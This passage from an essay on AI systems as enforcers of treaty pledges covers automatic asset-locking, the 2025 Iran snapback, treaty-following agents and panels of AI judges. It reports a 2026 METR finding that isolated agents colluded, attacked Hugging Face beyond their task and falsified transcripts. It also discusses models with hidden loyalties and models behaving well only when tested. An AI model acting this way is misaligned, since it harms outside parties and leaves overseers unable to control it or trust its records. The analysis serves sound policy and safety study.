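### Assets that lock after a first strike

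A machine could also control assets that stay in the giver's territory. In what Patell and Guest call *automatic degradation*, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of the United States' key AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure if there were credible evidence that the country had launched a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts off power to important military data centres. They suggest thinking of this arrangement as escrow with the mechanism as the third party.

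A pledge of this kind could be very large, since nobody has to ship anything abroad, and losing it would weaken the attacker in the war it had just started. But such a pledge also gives a rival a strong reason to forge the evidence. Tricking a custodian into keeping an American deposit would cost the United States money, while setting off the switch would disarm it, and the rival could then attack.

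Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation with *active shields*, weapons that can fire only after their owner has come under attack. An enemy has to hide an attack to defeat a shield, perhaps by jamming a signal, but has to fake one to set off degradation falsely. Faking a properly signed message may be harder than jamming it, but fooling radar or seismic sensors may be easier than hiding every trace of a real attack.

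Honest errors could be a serious problem too, because first strikes are so rare. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a first strike, which the system would almost certainly detect, and a 1% chance of a false alarm. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, and over 20 years there would be an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

Locking the assets for a limited time, instead of destroying them, would reduce the harm from mistakes. It would also weaken the penalty for a real first strike, since an attacker that had already crushed its rival could wait for the lock to expire. The United States might also build new systems without the lock. Patell and Guest suggest, still more speculatively, that the mechanism could treat building them as a breach in itself.

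The paper leaves open whether anyone should be able to stop the penalty once it has begun. Someone with that power could prevent a disaster after a false alarm, but a dominant state might force them to use it. The nearest precedent it cites is a clause about UN sanctions on Iran.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

When the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015, it included a way to restore the sanctions it was lifting, known as *snapback*. As UN News (2025) explains, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

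Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but the snapback clause reversed this by letting Britain, France or the United States veto continued sanctions relief. The European Union had tried a similar reversal with its budget deposits, which came to nothing because the officials who had to start the process were reluctant to. Snapback let governments that had a quarrel with Iran start the process.

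France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025 (bne IntelliNews, *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*, 2025). On 19 September South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency, put a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted to a vote. It needed nine votes and got four, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria (Mishra, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*, 2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions for six months also got four votes (Massoud, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*, 2025). On the night of 27 September six old resolutions came back into force, and the European Union immediately reimposed its own sanctions.

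The clause therefore worked as its drafters intended, but it did not settle the argument. No neutral judge had to find that Iran had broken the deal. Iran said the move had no legal or logical justification, and Russia and its allies argued that the Europeans had not kept their side of the deal and so had no right to use the clause, according to The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025). The United States met a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt.

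At a United Nations meeting on 26 September, one supporter of the sanctions insisted that every member state had to comply fully. An analyst quoted by The National expected some countries to enforce them and others to refuse. The clause had made the decision automatic, but the penalty still depended on banks and customs officers worldwide. An AI judge might have assessed the evidence against Iran more fairly, but it would have had no more power to make a Russian bank comply.

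The penalty also made Iran harder to monitor, because Iran responded by moving to suspend an agreement with the IAEA's nuclear inspectors (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Snapback, a non-military penalty, did not prevent the United States and Israel from bombing Iran again five months later.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI systems might also prevent some breaches, leaving less for a pledge to deter. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. For example, an agent working for an intelligence service might write reports and plan operations but refuse to attack a rival's power grid if the treaty forbade it.

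If such agents did most of a government's work, a leader who wanted to break the treaty would have to find people or other AI systems to do it. That would reduce the expected gain from cheating, so a smaller pledge would be enough. Maas and Olasunkanmi also hope that if rivals could confirm that a government's agents followed the treaty, they would have less need for intrusive monitoring of everything the agents did.

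The difficulty is that the government controls its own agents. MIRI notes that the written specifications developers use to shape a model's behaviour are far from reliable, and a government with the weights could remove the safeguards anyway. Secure processors might help by restricting the state's chips to a version of the model that both sides have approved, but only if the state had no large stock of other chips.

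Two governments' AI agents might also read the same clause differently, each in its own side's favour. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having agents apply the existing international rules for interpreting treaties, or giving each treaty its own rules and a body to settle disputes. They argue that international law should hold a state responsible for what its agents do. A pledge would need this rule, because otherwise a state could blame its breach on a faulty machine and ask for its deposit back.

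### Greed, hesitation and mercy

An AI enforcer would have no use of its own for money or uranium, so it should have no reason to keep a pledge after the giver has performed. $\alpha$ would then be zero, and the pledge's size would have no upper limit. This assumes that nobody who wants the pledge can control the AI. Schelling's worry about a custodian who takes a bribe would apply instead to the people who can update the AI's software.

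A machine would also be more likely to carry out a forfeiture, so pledges could be much smaller. Suppose a state would gain 3 by cheating and inspectors would catch it 75% of the time. If a human custodian would carry out only one forfeiture in five, the pledge has to be worth 20 to offset that gain. If a machine would carry out all of them, a pledge of 4 is enough.

States could read a machine's rules before they joined and test them on past disputes. Petrie and colleagues want their whole design to be open to inspection. Such inspection is realistic for a short program that checks whether a licence has expired, but much less so for a large AI model that weighs ambiguous evidence, because nobody can yet examine a model's weights and predict all its verdicts.

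Such a model might have a hidden loyalty. Its developers could train it to judge fairly in ordinary cases but favour their own country when the stakes were high, and tests might never reproduce that situation. The two sides could each supply a model and require both to report a breach before finding that one had occurred. If each model detects 90% of breaches and wrongly reports one 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, together they will detect 81% and make a false finding only 0.25% of the time. But a disloyal model could block every finding against its own country. If a neutral country supplied a third model and any two were enough for a verdict, one model could not block a finding alone. Neutral judges served a similar purpose on the tribunal in The Hague.

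Strict enforcement also has drawbacks. When Iran stopped refilling its security account in 1992, a machine might have confiscated the remaining money or closed the account. The tribunal imposed no penalty, and the American claimants still got their money. In 2025 the Europeans offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, cooperated with inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran didn't accept the terms, but a fully automatic trigger would have made the offer impossible. Programmers could build in a grace period, though a state that meant to cheat would use all of it.

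The same inflexibility makes threats more believable. A state could give a program control of its missiles, with orders to fire unless a neighbour hands over a province, and then truthfully say that it cannot call the program off. If the neighbour had already set up a program that never gives in, the two states might go to war even though neither government wanted to. A treaty could reduce this danger by giving the enforcer power only over assets that the states themselves have pledged.

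Keeping a person in charge does not prevent every mistake. In 2003 an American air-defence system misidentified a British aircraft as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to overrule the computer, but trusted its classification.

### How trustworthy AI systems were in 2026

No one has tested an AI system as the guardian of a treaty, but an incident in July 2026 bears on whether states could trust one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Some identified the attack as outside their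 assigned task and joined in anyway.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, though only on a small scale. Even occasional falsification would be serious in an AI enforcer, because states would rely on its records to check whether it had judged fairly. The cooperation between agents is just as worrying for a panel of AI judges, because if the judges can work together, their errors are not independent and the rate of false findings could be far above 0.25%.

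These agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. An enforcer would have a different job and, presumably, much closer supervision. But supervision was itself a problem, because the investigators had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable.

The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that an enforcer would need strong defences against other AI systems. A state whose own AI systems could break into the enforcer's computers might be able to take back its pledge without sending soldiers.

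States would also find it hard to test an AI enforcer before relying on it. According to MIRI, AI capabilities in 2026 were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A model that could distinguish a test from a real crisis might behave well only in the test.

### Could a pledge replace coercion?

A pledge can replace coercion if that means only that the penalty involves no violence. A custodian that keeps a deposit, or a machine that deletes a key, punishes a state without attacking anyone. An AI enforcer would make such penalties quicker and more certain.

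Confiscating a pledge may not undo the breach. Suppose a state seizes a province and the enforcer immediately confiscates the state's whole pledge. The state then has none of the pledge left to lose by staying. The enforcer could instead confiscate a tenth of the pledge for each week of occupation. This would give the state a reason to leave, but only if it valued the province less than the remaining instalments. Otherwise, somebody would have to drive the state out or accept the loss.

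Pledges do not eliminate the need for force, because someone has to protect the enforcer's building and power supply, and the asset if it is physical. Most of the designs shift the need for force from responding to a breach to guarding the pledge.

That would be an improvement, because a government must be willing to start or join a war to punish an aggressor by force. Guards protecting a pledge only have to keep raiders out until the enforcer has destroyed the pledge or made it unusable. If the enforcer needs ten minutes to confirm a breach, the guards have to hold out for ten minutes. A faster enforcer would need fewer guards but would have less time to notice that an alarm was false.

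The giver could still use its strength to pressure the host. It could threaten the host months before the breach, or offer protection and then threaten to withdraw it. A host that depended on the giver might hand over the pledge without resisting. The best hosts would be states that can resist pressure from both sides, and there may be very few of them.

A pledge can only supplement coercion when the state giving it expects to become much stronger than everyone else. Such a state might overwhelm the guards or break into the enforcer, and it might not mind losing the asset. *International Security Applications* assumes that other states will retaliate when secure processors reveal a violation. The processors mainly help by revealing it early enough for retaliation to work. A pledge could make a rising state slower to cheat while its rivals are still strong enough to respond.

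States that wanted to try an AI enforcer could start by giving it powers they could easily take back. The AI might assess the evidence and lock assets for a few days while a panel of people from several countries decided whether to make the loss permanent. The panel would sometimes hesitate, and if it confirmed only 80% of justified forfeitures, the pledge would have to be 25% larger to deter a breach as well as one that a machine was certain to collect.
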